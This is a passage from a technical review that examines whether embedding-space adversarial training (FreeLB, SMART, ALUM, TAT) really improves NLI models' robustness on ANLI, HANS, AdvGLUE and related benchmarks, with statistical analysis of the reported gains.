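or 0.9 percentage points. The difference between two models tested on separate samples of this size has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so SMART's gain of 2.1 points could plausibly be anything from −0.3 to 4.5. ALUM's interval is almost the same, and FreeLB's runs from −1.2 to 3.6. Among the methods in the table, only InfoBERT with FreeLB has an interval that excludes zero.

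This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the models answered the same questions. If both tend to get the same examples right, much of the chance variation cancels out. Whether the gain is significant then depends on how many examples only one model gets right. A gain of 2.0 points is 64 more correct answers, which would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if only one model was right on fewer than about a third of the 3,200 examples. Two models that both started from RoBERTa might well agree that often, but the published totals don't show how often they did.

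Sampling error also doesn't include the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues average five runs for their RoBERTa results on ordinary benchmarks but don't mention doing so for ANLI. Small changes to the training data can also affect scores. When Nie and colleagues added FEVER to the other three datasets, BERT's score fell from 50.5% to 49.3%, a change as large as FreeLB's test gain.

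Another weakness of the comparisons with RoBERTa is that the baseline's test score comes from a different team. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for up to ten passes through the data, considered four learning rates and three batch sizes, and selected the model that did best on the development set. Jiang and colleagues considered a similar range and also tried three weights for the adversarial penalty. Selecting the best of many attempts inflates the development score. It does not inflate the test score in the same way, but more tuning often improves that score too. Nie and colleagues tuned their round 2 model, but they do not describe how they tuned the final RoBERTa used as the baseline.

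ALUM's RoBERTa had also been pretrained for longer. As a control, Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa extra pretraining without the adversarial penalty and found essentially no change on MNLI or a sentiment task. The extra pretraining alone is therefore less likely to explain ALUM's gain, but Liu and colleagues did not report the control's score on ANLI.

### A better-matched test on BERT-base

The most reliable result for ALUM comes from the smaller BERT-base. Liu and colleagues pretrained all the models themselves and fine-tuned them in the same way, without adversarial training at that stage. They compared ALUM with both the usual BERT-base and a standard BERT trained for about as long as ALUM.

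| Model | ANLI development | ANLI test | MNLI, familiar genres | MNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.2% | 47.4% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| BERT-base, trained longer | 48.9% | 47.8% | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| ALUM on BERT-base | 52.6% | 50.1% | 85.8% | 86.1% |

ALUM beat the longer-trained BERT by 2.3 points on the ANLI test. This is a little less than two standard errors if we ignore the overlap in examples, so the test result alone is not conclusive. But ALUM also led by 3.7 points on the development set, and it was ahead in every round of both sets. A real improvement of two or three points is the most natural explanation. The longer training alone had added only 0.4 points.

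ALUM and SMART both removed a smaller share of the errors on ANLI than on the ordinary examples in MNLI. The longer-trained BERT got 52.2% of the ANLI test wrong and ALUM got 49.9% wrong, so ALUM removed about 4% of the errors. On MNLI it removed about 5% of the errors in familiar genres and 9% in genres that the fine-tuning data did not cover. SMART on RoBERTa removed about 5% of the errors on ANLI (using the 55.0% baseline) and about 9% on MNLI, where accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.1%. If the training mainly gave resistance to adversaries, one would expect it to remove a larger share of the errors on ANLI.

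Wang and colleagues appear to have mistaken ALUM's BERT-base scores for BERT-large scores. Their comparison of BERT models uses BERT-large, but the scores they give for ALUM match those of ALUM on BERT-base in every round. In their comparison, ALUM beats InfoBERT on the development set and loses to it on the test set. They conclude from this that ALUM overfits the development set, but the ALUM model was much smaller than its competitors. It still scored 50.1%, slightly higher than the 49.3% that Nie and colleagues obtained with standard BERT-large.

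### A larger gain from less data

SMART's largest gain on ANLI comes from training on ANLI alone, without MNLI, SNLI or FEVER. Jiang and colleagues report 56.9% on the test set in this setting. For standard RoBERTa trained on the same data, Nie and colleagues report 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0% on the three rounds, which average 51.9% when weighted by size. The gain of 5.0 points is about four standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. But the baseline again comes from another team, and differences in tuning could account for part of the gap.

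| Training data | Standard RoBERTa-large | SMART | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 51.9% | 56.9% | 5.0 |
| ANLI, MNLI, SNLI and FEVER | 55.0% | 57.1% | 2.1 |

ANLI has about 163,000 training examples, while SNLI and MNLI together have about 943,000. Adding SNLI, MNLI and FEVER to the ANLI training data improved standard fine-tuning by about three points but SMART by only 0.2. SMART trained on ANLI alone did better than standard fine-tuning trained on all four datasets.

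Adding ordinary inference data to the training set removes more than half of SMART's advantage on ANLI. This is expected if SMART mainly limits overfitting, since extra examples leave less overfitting for its penalty to correct. General resistance to adversaries would not obviously explain the drop, because ordinary inference data prepares a model poorly for ANLI.

The evidence for the pattern is weaker than that for the five-point gain. The two gains differ by 2.9 points, with a standard error of up to about 1.8, so chance could explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues tested the pattern more directly on SNLI by adding SMART to a BERT model that had already learned several tasks. SMART improved accuracy by 0.6 points with 549 training examples and 0.8 with 5,493, but only 0.1 with all 549,367. On SciTail, a set of science questions, the gain stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 points regardless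 of the amount of data.

It is also somewhat surprising that overfitting would lower RoBERTa's score by several points when it has 163,000 training examples, about 65 times as many as RTE provides. The unchecked labels in ANLI's training data may be part of the reason. A model can fit a wrong label by making an exception for that one example, and the smoothness penalty discourages such exceptions. Mixing in the larger datasets makes the unchecked examples a much smaller share of the training data, which could also reduce the benefit of SMART.

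## Whether the gain is resistance to human adversaries

SMART and ALUM improved scores on ANLI for models trained on ANLI's own examples. For models trained only on ordinary data, embedding-space training makes little difference on ANLI, though it helps more on a related reading test.

### Training without ANLI's examples

In their InfoBERT paper, Wang and colleagues tested FreeLB by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large and BERT-large on only SNLI and MNLI, then evaluating them on all three rounds of ANLI.

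| Model and training | R1 test | R2 test | R3 test | Whole test | Whole development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, standard | 49.2% | 27.6% | 24.8% | 33.2% | 33.8% |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 48.1% | 30.4% | 26.3% | 34.4% | 35.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, InfoBERT | 47.3% | 31.2% | 31.1% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| BERT-large, standard | 21.8% | 28.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 26.6% |
| BERT-large, FreeLB | 22.2% | 28.5% | 30.8% | 27.4% | 28.3% |

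FreeLB adds 1.2 points to RoBERTa's test score and 0.9 to BERT's, each about one standard error or less. The development scores also rise, by 1.4 and 1.7 points, so FreeLB probably helps slightly. RoBERTa with FreeLB still does hardly better than guessing, which would score about 33%, though Wang and colleagues take these results as evidence that adversarial training improves robustness.

Human-written training examples have a much larger effect than FreeLB. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 31.1% after training on SNLI and MNLI, and 32.8% with FEVER added. Adding ANLI's training set raised the score to about 55%, a gain of 22 points, which is roughly eighteen times FreeLB's gain.

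Even those examples gave little protection against new tricks. BERT is the clearest case because the round 2 and round 3 examples weren't written to fool it. Training on the round 1 examples raised BERT's accuracy on round 1 from zero to 44.2%, but only from 28.9% to 32.6% on round 2 and from 28.8% to 29.3% on round 3. If training on human-written attacks helps this little on later rounds, it is not surprising that training on tiny shifts in the embeddings also helps little.

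Small gains are also hard to interpret when a model starts below chance. RoBERTa does worse than guessing on rounds 2 and 3 because their test sets contain only examples that fooled a RoBERTa model. Such a model can gain accuracy just by relying less on misleading cues, even if it learns no useful ones. InfoBERT's results are consistent with this. On both the test and development sets, it moved RoBERTa's accuracy closer to chance (33%) in every round, lowering the score on round 1 and raising it on rounds 2 and 3. FreeLB's test gain also came entirely from rounds 2 and 3, although its development scores rose by similar amounts in all three rounds.

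### Distracting sentences in a reading test

The strongest evidence that the training gives real resistance comes from Adversarial SQuAD. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out words from a passage. The adversarial version adds a sentence to the passage that shares words with the question and seems to contain the answer. If the question asks where a general signed a treaty, the added sentence might name the city where a merchant signed a contract. The test has two versions, AddSent and the easier AddOneSent.

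Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on ordinary SQuAD only. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The BERT-base results come from Liu and colleagues.

| Model and training | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, standard | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 93.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, InfoBERT | 93.5 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
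| RoBERTa-large, InfoBERT with FreeLB | 93.7 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| BERT-base, trained longer | 89.6 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| BERT-base, ALUM | 90.8 | 60.4 | 69.8 |

FreeLB gains 3.4 points on AddSent but only 0.3 on ordinary SQuAD. It closes 13% of the gap to a perfect score on AddSent and 5% on ordinary SQuAD. The model had no adversarial examples to learn from, but the larger gain on AddSent is what one would expect from resistance to adversaries. Better fine-tuning does not easily explain the difference, unless RoBERTa's ordinary SQuAD score is already so high that further improvement hardly shows.

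ALUM's results on BERT-base give less support to that reading. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 6.4 points on AddSent over the BERT model with less pretraining, but the gain over the longer-trained model is 4.2 points. ALUM closes about 10% of the gap on AddSent and 12% on both AddOneSent and ordinary SQuAD, so it helps no more with distracting sentences than with ordinary questions.

Handcrafted rules produced this test's distracting sentences, and crowd workers then corrected them. These workers were not acting as adversaries the way ANLI's writers were, so the test measures resistance to one fixed trick. InfoBERT does better than FreeLB on this test without training on shifted embeddings, and combining the two methods gives slightly lower adversarial scores than InfoBERT alone. FreeLB's gain seems real, but other kinds of regularisation can also produce it.

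### Human-written examples in AdvGLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT on AdvGLUE, a benchmark that covers fourteen kinds of attack. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary data from GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI. Much of AdvGLUE consists of automated word substitutions, which are a different threat from human adversaries. Four parts are human-made: examples from ANLI, examples from Adversarial SQuAD, StressTest questions about numbers, and CheckList questions, built from expert templates, about negation and the order of events.

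| RoBERTa-large with | ANLI (193 examples) | Adversarial SQuAD (57) | StressTest (194) | CheckList (303) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 16.6% | 35.1% | 28.4% | 37.8% |
| SMART | 15.5% | 31.6% | 28.4% | 39.3% |
| FreeLB | 29.0% | 64.9% | 23.7% | 66.9% |
| InfoBERT | 14.5% | 43.9% | 42.3% | 34.3% |

SMART showed no sign of resistance to human writers here. It got two fewer examples right than standard RoBERTa on ANLI and two fewer on Adversarial SQuAD. The same SMART model beat standard RoBERTa on all five kinds of automated word-level attack, so any protection it had against those attacks did not carry over to these two tests.

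FreeLB got 56 of the ANLI examples right and standard RoBERTa got 32, a difference too large to be explained by the small sample. But FreeLB's accuracy on these examples, 29%, is still below chance. On all the adversarial MNLI examples together, FreeLB was less accurate than standard RoBERTa, at 31.6% against 50.8% in familiar genres and 27.6% against 39.6% in others. FreeLB's scores would show this pattern if its answers to unusual inputs had become close to random, because that would raise accuracy on the ANLI examples, where RoBERTa is far below chance, and lower it on the rest. The published results cannot confirm that this is the cause.

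FreeLB's high score on the Adversarial SQuAD examples has a similar weakness. Wang, Xu and colleagues turned these examples into a yes-or-no task, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The correct label is always "not answered", so a model could score higher by giving that label more often, without getting any better at recognizing answers.

InfoBERT also gave different results in the two studies. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy by three points on the full ANLI test in the first study but lowered it by two points on the 193 ANLI examples in AdvGLUE. Gains of a few points in models trained without ANLI data may therefore depend on the training run or the choice of examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues find that SMART and FreeLB help overall, but they call the robustness gains from existing methods only incremental.

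### Which rounds improve

When models do train on ANLI, the gains are uneven across the rounds. The table shows the change in test accuracy relative to standard RoBERTa-large or BERT-large. For ALUM on BERT-base, the baseline is a standard model with a similar amount of pretraining time.

| Comparison | R1, written against BERT | R2, written against RoBERTa | R3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
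| FreeLB on RoBERTa-large | −0.5 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| SMART on RoBERTa-large | −1.4 | +0.9 | +5.9 |
| ALUM on RoBERTa-large | −1.5 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| XLNet instead of RoBERTa-large | −6.2 | +1.8 | +3.9 |
| FreeLB on BERT-large | +2.9 | −1.5 | +1.3 |
| ALUM on BERT-base | +3.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 |

SMART and ALUM both lose about 1.5 points on round 1 of ANLI and gain about 3.6 on rounds 2 and 3 combined. Round 1 has 1,000 examples, so the loss is within sampling error and there may be no real change there. But their entire ANLI gain comes from the rounds that people wrote against RoBERTa, the model that SMART and ALUM modify. If the two methods made RoBERTa generally harder to fool, one would expect improvement in all three rounds.

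This could result from how Nie and colleagues selected the examples. Suppose models A, B and C each misclassify 100 hypotheses from the same set of 1,000, and researchers build a test from the 100 that A misclassified. If B misclassifies 55 of those and C misclassifies 51, B scores 45% and C scores 49%. C appears to be four points more robust than B, yet all three models are equally accurate on the full set. Any change that made RoBERTa's mistakes less like those of the original RoBERTa would raise its score on rounds 2 and 3 in the same way.

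XLNet's scores fit this explanation. It had no adversarial training and is less accurate than RoBERTa on MNLI (89.6% against 91.0%) and on round 1, but it beats RoBERTa by an average of 2.9 points on rounds 2 and 3. Switching to a somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes therefore gives most of the improvement that SMART and ALUM show on those rounds.

If the explanation is right, the pattern should reverse for BERT, and on the test set it does. FreeLB and ALUM improve BERT most on round 1, which people wrote against BERT. These differences are small enough to be chance, but in the development data, four of the five adversarially trained models in the table also gain more on the rounds written against their own base model. The exception is FreeLB on RoBERTa, which gains on round 1 and loses slightly on rounds 2 and 3 combined.

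### The model in the loop

Other studies show more directly that a test can be unusually hard for the model people wrote it against. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a range of models on SNLI and MNLI. Most scored at about chance on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, but RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance.

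Phang and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with AFLite, an algorithm that makes an existing test harder by removing the examples that are easy for a chosen model. AFLite fits many simple classifiers to the model's internal representations and discards the examples that they usually classify correctly. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 models. All but the weakest models dropped several places in the ranking on data filtered with their own pretrained model, and none rose.

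Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, compared the models that human writers had tried to fool. For each kind of reasoning in the round 3 development set, they measured the average probability that a model gave to the correct label. The BERT model attacked in round 1 gave 0.29 to 0.34. The RoBERTa model attacked in round 3 gave only 0.20 to 0.25, although it is stronger and had trained on the first two rounds of ANLI. On the round 1 examples, RoBERTa was far ahead of BERT.

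Even a new training run changes which examples fool a model. Wang and colleagues' BERT-large scored 21.8% on round 1, where the BERT model that people attacked, trained on the same two datasets, scored zero. The effect also appears in visual question answering, where models answer questions about pictures. Sheng, Singh and colleagues had people write questions to fool one model, which scored 10.3% on the resulting test (*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, 2021). A copy trained from a different random seed scored 26.6%, about the same as unrelated models. Part of that difference may arise because the researchers used the new dataset's validation questions to choose among versions of the copy.

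ALUM's extra pretraining could also have made it differ from the original RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues' control model had the extra pretraining but no adversarial penalty, so its ANLI scores would help separate the effects of the two, but none have been published.

The model-in-the-loop explanation is still an inference, because nobody has published how much the mistakes of SMART or ALUM overlap with those of standard RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues caution that ANLI and the other human-written dataset they examined were written against too few models to support firm conclusions. They found that adversarial examples are harder for models in general, so a higher score on them may still partly reflect a better model. Round 3 also has a different mix of genres from the other rounds, so a method that handles varied text better would gain there for that reason instead.

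Disputed labels are a less likely cause of the gains, because ANLI seems to contain few disputed or ambiguous examples. The expert annotator in Williams and colleagues' study disagreed with the label on only 2% to 3% of the development examples and found about another 3% ambiguous. The method might benefit from a test with many such examples, since AFLite tends to keep examples on which human annotators disagree and SMART does well on ambiguous ones.

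### What a model can learn from the hypothesis alone

Some of the gain on ANLI could also come from the wording of the hypotheses. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses without their premises. Such a model cannot do the task as intended, but it can still learn how people tend to phrase hypotheses for each label. For instance, writers may use more negatives when they need a contradiction.

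| RoBERTa-large with | Training data | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | ANLI, MNLI, SNLI and FEVER | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Hypothesis only | ANLI, MNLI, SNLI and FEVER | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI and SNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |

On rounds 2 and 3, access to the premise raises accuracy by only 2.6 and 1.6 points. ALUM's gains on those rounds are larger, at 3.2 and 4.0 points. They might come from better use of the premise or from more reliable use of wording, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. The ANLI comparisons for SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT lack the obvious control, which is to train each method on hypotheses alone and check whether it still beats standard training by a similar amount.

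Nie and colleagues attribute the narrow margin to the difficulty of the test. They argue that the training data are sound, because RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone reaches about 86% on MNLI, as good as BERT trained on MNLI and SNLI. This shows that a model can learn real inference from ANLI, but it could also learn the writers' habits from the same examples.

The same problem affects the large benefit of ANLI's training data. Averaged over the whole test, adding ANLI and FEVER to the training data raises the hypothesis-only score by 14 points, from 31.6% to 46.0%, compared with a gain of 24 points when the model also sees the premises. The wording of the hypotheses could therefore account for more than half of the benefit, so the gap between FreeLB and training on ANLI overstates how much a model learns about resisting attack from the human-written examples.

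### What a live attack would test

All of these tests use examples that people or rules produced before the adversarially trained model existed, whereas a real adversary could study the model's answers and adapt. ANLI's writers may have adapted in this way, since their examples changed between rounds. Williams and colleagues found that the share of development examples that depended on numbers fell from 41% in round 1 to 20% in round 3, while the share that depended on basic matters such as negation, comparison and idiom rose from 31% to 50%. The new sources of text in round 3 probably contributed to this change, and RoBERTa's improvement on numerical examples after it trained on the earlier rounds may have too.

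There appears to be no published experiment in which people attacked both a language model trained with FreeLB, SMART, ALUM or TAT and a matched standard model under the same conditions. The gain on ANLI therefore cannot show whether such training makes a model harder for a determined person to fool.

The closest evidence comes from models of images and text. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced VILLA, which adds adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning to one such model, UNITER. VILLA shifts the embeddings of both the image and the text rather than the pixels and words, as the survey *From text to multimodal* (2023) notes. Sheng and colleagues tested both models on their human-written questions. The smaller versions scored almost the same, at 25.1% for VILLA and 25.2% for UNITER, while the larger VILLA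 scored 25.8% and the larger UNITER 26.9%.

Sheng and colleagues comment that VILLA's training may help against automatically generated attacks but seems to help less against people. Their comparison is a weak test of this. People had written the questions against a different model, and always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 27.4%, more than any of these four models. Any advantage VILLA normally has was also already missing on ordinary questions, where it did worse than UNITER in their experiment. Gan and colleagues had found VILLA better than UNITER on every type of question.

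Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, collected another set of questions over several rounds and found that non-experts could easily fool leading models. This shows that the models were vulnerable, but measuring the effect of adversarial training requires comparing how often the same writers fool models that differ only in whether they received it.

A direct experiment on text would be easy to design. Researchers would fine-tune one RoBERTa model normally and another with SMART, using the same data and the same amount of tuning. For each premise, writers would try to fool one of the two models, chosen at random, without knowing which it was. Other people would check the writers' labels, as in ANLI. The main result would be the share of hypotheses that fooled each model and passed the check. For ANLI's round 3 models, that share was 8.6%. The experiment would need about 3,900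 hypotheses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one fifth, to 6.9%, at the 5% significance level. It would need more if success varied greatly between writers. ANLI's third round produced more than 100,000 examples.

The same experiment could test the model-in-the-loop explanation. Researchers would also test each model on the examples written against the other. If SMART only changed which examples fooled RoBERTa, writers would fool both models equally often, and each model would do better on the examples written against the other than on its own. If SMART made RoBERTa more resistant, writers would fool the SMART-trained model less often, even with time to learn its weaknesses.

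## HANS and contrast sets

HANS tests for one weakness, treating shared words as a sign of entailment. ANLI's writers could attack a model in any way they liked, so a higher ANLI score does not show which weakness was reduced. The reported gains are also larger on HANS than on ANLI. Targeted adversarial training (TAT) raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 55.4% to 65.8%. But HANS scores vary a great deal between near-identical training runs, and two other research groups got about 62% from BERT-base without adversarial training.

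### The three shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS around three rules of thumb that often give the right answer but are not valid reasoning. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken stretch of its text. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

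| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | MNLI training pairs that support the heuristic | MNLI training pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

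The counts overlap, because every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence consists of shared words. By these counts, the shortcuts are usually right on MNLI, which suggests why a model trained on it would learn them. The 261 contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the shortcuts, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negative that the hypothesis lacks. A model could handle those 133 with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

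In the counterpart to the table's first row, "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge". Swapping the two nouns in the premise removes the entailment without changing which words appear. A model that relies only on word overlap predicts "entailment" for both pairs and gets one right.

HANS has ten templates for each of its three heuristics. The heuristic gives the right answer on five of them and the wrong answer on the other five. Each template has 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen chose the vocabulary so that every sentence is plausible, which stops a model from rejecting a hypothesis just because it describes something odd.

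The test uses two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear in these pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. A model trained on MNLI predicts one of three labels, so the scoring counts both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Since half of the pairs are entailments, a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

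A score slightly above 50% usually means that a model does almost perfectly on one half of the test and very badly on the other. Mechanical Turk workers did about equally well on both halves, averaging 75% on the entailments and 77% on the non-entailments. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

Suitable training data largely removes the problem. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS. It probably did so partly by memorising the templates, since it did well on some kinds of sentence left out of the added data but scored 0% on others.

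### TAT's comparison

Pereira and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI in four ways and tested each model on HANS.

| Training | MNLI, familiar genres | HANS | MNLI errors removed | HANS errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 55.4% | | |
| FreeLB | 85.4% | 62.0% | 6% | 15% |
| VAT | 85.5% | 62.5% | 6% | 16% |
| TAT | 86.2% | 65.8% | 11% | 23% |

All three methods removed a share of errors on HANS more than twice as large as on MNLI. But on ANLI, SMART and ALUM removed a smaller share than on MNLI. Taken at face value, the HANS results are therefore some of the best evidence that embedding-space training does more than improve fine-tuning in general.

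The models are still far from solving the test. Standard BERT-base usually gets about 98% of the entailment half right. If these models do too, their accuracy on the other half, where the shortcuts fail, was about 13% after standard training (2 × 55.4 − 98) and 34% after TAT.

### One hundred runs of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but their scores varied widely on part of HANS.

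| HANS category | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailment | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| Subsequence, entailment | 98% | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| Constituent, entailment | 96% | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailment | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

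The spread is even wider within the lexical overlap category. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. No run got more than 4% of passives like the one about the actor and the judge right.

The six categories are the same size, so the average overall score was about 56.7%. Pereira and colleagues report a similar 55.4% for standard training, so an unusually low baseline is unlikely to explain their gains. The standard deviation of the overall score is about 2.1 points if the three non-entailment categories vary independently, and about 3.0 if they are perfectly correlated.

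The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, or roughly 3.0 to 4.2 points. FreeLB's gain of 6.6 points is 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations, VAT's gain of 7.1 points is 1.7 to 2.4, and TAT's gain of 10.4 points is 2.5 to 3.5. If each score comes from one run, luck could plausibly explain either FreeLB's or VAT's gain on its own, but probably not all of TAT's. A run that matched the best result in every row of the table would score about 65%, slightly less than TAT.

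Pereira and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds, so these estimates use the variance from another group's training runs. Averages over several seeds would make the gains more convincing. All three methods beat the baseline, which also supports the gains, but less than three separate experiments would, because the methods share that baseline. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, also found that VAT improved on standard BERT on HANS, although the team included several of TAT's developers.

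The same 100 runs weaken the argument based on shares of errors. Models with almost identical MNLI accuracy can differ by 50 points on a HANS category, so MNLI accuracy is a poor predictor of a run's score there. A method could shift HANS scores a lot by changing which of many equally good solutions training reaches. McCoy, Min and Linzen think the variation arises this way, because the loss has many minima that fit the training data equally well. Pereira and colleagues found that TAT leads to a wider and flatter minimum, so it might favour solutions that rely less on shortcuts. If so, it should also make HANS scores vary less between seeds, which would be easy to check.

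### Why a large test gives unstable scores

HANS has 30,000 examples, which would normally make a score very precise. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, showed why it does not. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 otherwise. Over many training runs, the variance of accuracy on N examples is

(1/N²) · Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) · Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

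The first term shrinks as a test grows, but the second does not if the examples are so alike that a model tends to get them right or wrong together. For BERT-base on HANS, the first term alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual figure over ten runs was 1.51. By this measure, the 30,000 examples carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Examples from the same template share their structure and much of their vocabulary, and Zhou and colleagues found that predictions on them often change together.

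The choice of when to stop training also affects HANS scores, which fluctuate during training while MNLI scores stay smooth. In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues set aside a fifth of HANS as a test. The average test score was 61.6% when they chose the stopping point by MNLI accuracy and 64.3% when they chose it by accuracy on the rest of HANS, a difference that comes entirely from the choice of stopping point.

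Their standard BERT-base also averaged 62.3% on all of HANS, about the same as FreeLB and VAT in the TAT comparison. The SNLI data they added to training might explain the higher score, but Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, report 62.6% for standard BERT-base trained on MNLI. Ordinary differences in training can therefore raise the HANS score as much as FreeLB or VAT. Training length is one possible cause, since McCoy, Min and Linzen trained for three passes through the data and Korakakis and Vlachos for up to ten, but none of these studies isolates the cause.

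### Training aimed at shortcuts

Korakakis and Vlachos wanted to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts directly. Their method, minimax training, resembles embedding-space training in form, because one part of the algorithm tries to raise the loss while the other lowers it. The difference is in what the first part may change. It leaves the inputs alone and decides how much each training example counts:

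minimise over θ, maximise over φ: the sum over examples i of g(xᵢ, yᵢ; φ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here g is a small second network that assigns a weight to each example. After three passes of ordinary training, the main model has learned the shortcuts and has a low loss on examples that fit them. The second network can then raise the total loss only by giving more weight to the exceptions, such as an MNLI pair with "we never rejected people" in the premise and "We rejected people" in the hypothesis. Adding a constant to every weight ensures that the easy examples still contribute to training.

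| BERT-base | MNLI | HANS | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, in the TAT comparison | 84.5% | 55.4% | Not given |
| TAT | 86.2% | 65.8% | Not given |
| Standard, in the 100-run study | 84% | 56.7% | 100 |
| Standard, with SNLI added | 84.7% | 62.3% | 10 |
| Standard, in the minimax study | 84.4% | 62.6% | 5 |
| Minimax training | 83.6% | 72.8% | 5 |

The minimax scores varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points on HANS. When Korakakis and Vlachos inverted the weights, so that the easiest examples counted most, HANS accuracy fell to 59.6%. The gain therefore depends on which examples get the most weight. Five earlier methods for countering shortcuts scored between 66.3% and 70.5%, figures that Korakakis and Vlachos took from the original papers.

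Minimax training's final score is seven points higher than TAT's, which falls just short of the weakest of the five older methods. But the two methods improve on their own baselines by about the same amount, 10.4 points for TAT and 10.2 for minimax training. Which comparison is fairer depends on why the baselines differ. If better ordinary training already supplies part of what TAT adds, TAT would gain less over the stronger baseline. If the baselines differ for an unrelated reason, TAT's gains might carry over in full. Running both methods in the same code would settle this. Korakakis and Vlachos left out embedding-space methods because they thought such training could not be applied to sentence pairs, although FreeLB, SMART and TAT all work on them.

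The methods differ more clearly in their effect on ordinary accuracy. Minimax training lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.8 points, and all five older methods scored 0.1 to 2.1 points below standard BERT. The embedding-space methods FreeLB, VAT and TAT all raised MNLI accuracy. Stopping a model from using a shortcut loses some correct answers on MNLI, because the shortcut usually works there. The lack of such a loss with embedding-space training fits the idea that it improves fine-tuning and reduces reliance on shortcuts only as a side effect.

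A better HANS score also doesn't imply resistance to attack. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI after an algorithm discarded the easiest 90% of examples. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% on HANS's subsequence examples and from 21.7% to 38.5% on its constituent examples. But average accuracy on six kinds of automatically altered text fell from 79.7% to 64.3%. Much of that fall probably reflects a weaker model overall, since accuracy on ordinary SNLI dropped from 89.6% to 62.6%. Training the model instead to discount known biases gave smaller gains on HANS and slightly improved accuracy on altered text.

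Embedding-space training can also be added to training that targets shortcuts. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on separating the logic of an argument from its content. Its developers combined FreeLB with techniques for reducing content bias and got a ranking score of 57.53. They got the same score when they replaced FreeLB with a consistency penalty, which needs less compute, and they used the penalty version for their larger model.

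### Contrast sets and consistency

In a contrast set, a small edit to a test example usually changes the correct label. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from film reviews. BERT correctly classified "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller" as negative. Changing "unsatisfying" to "satisfying" makes the review positive, but BERT still classified it as negative, so its accuracy on the pair is 50%.

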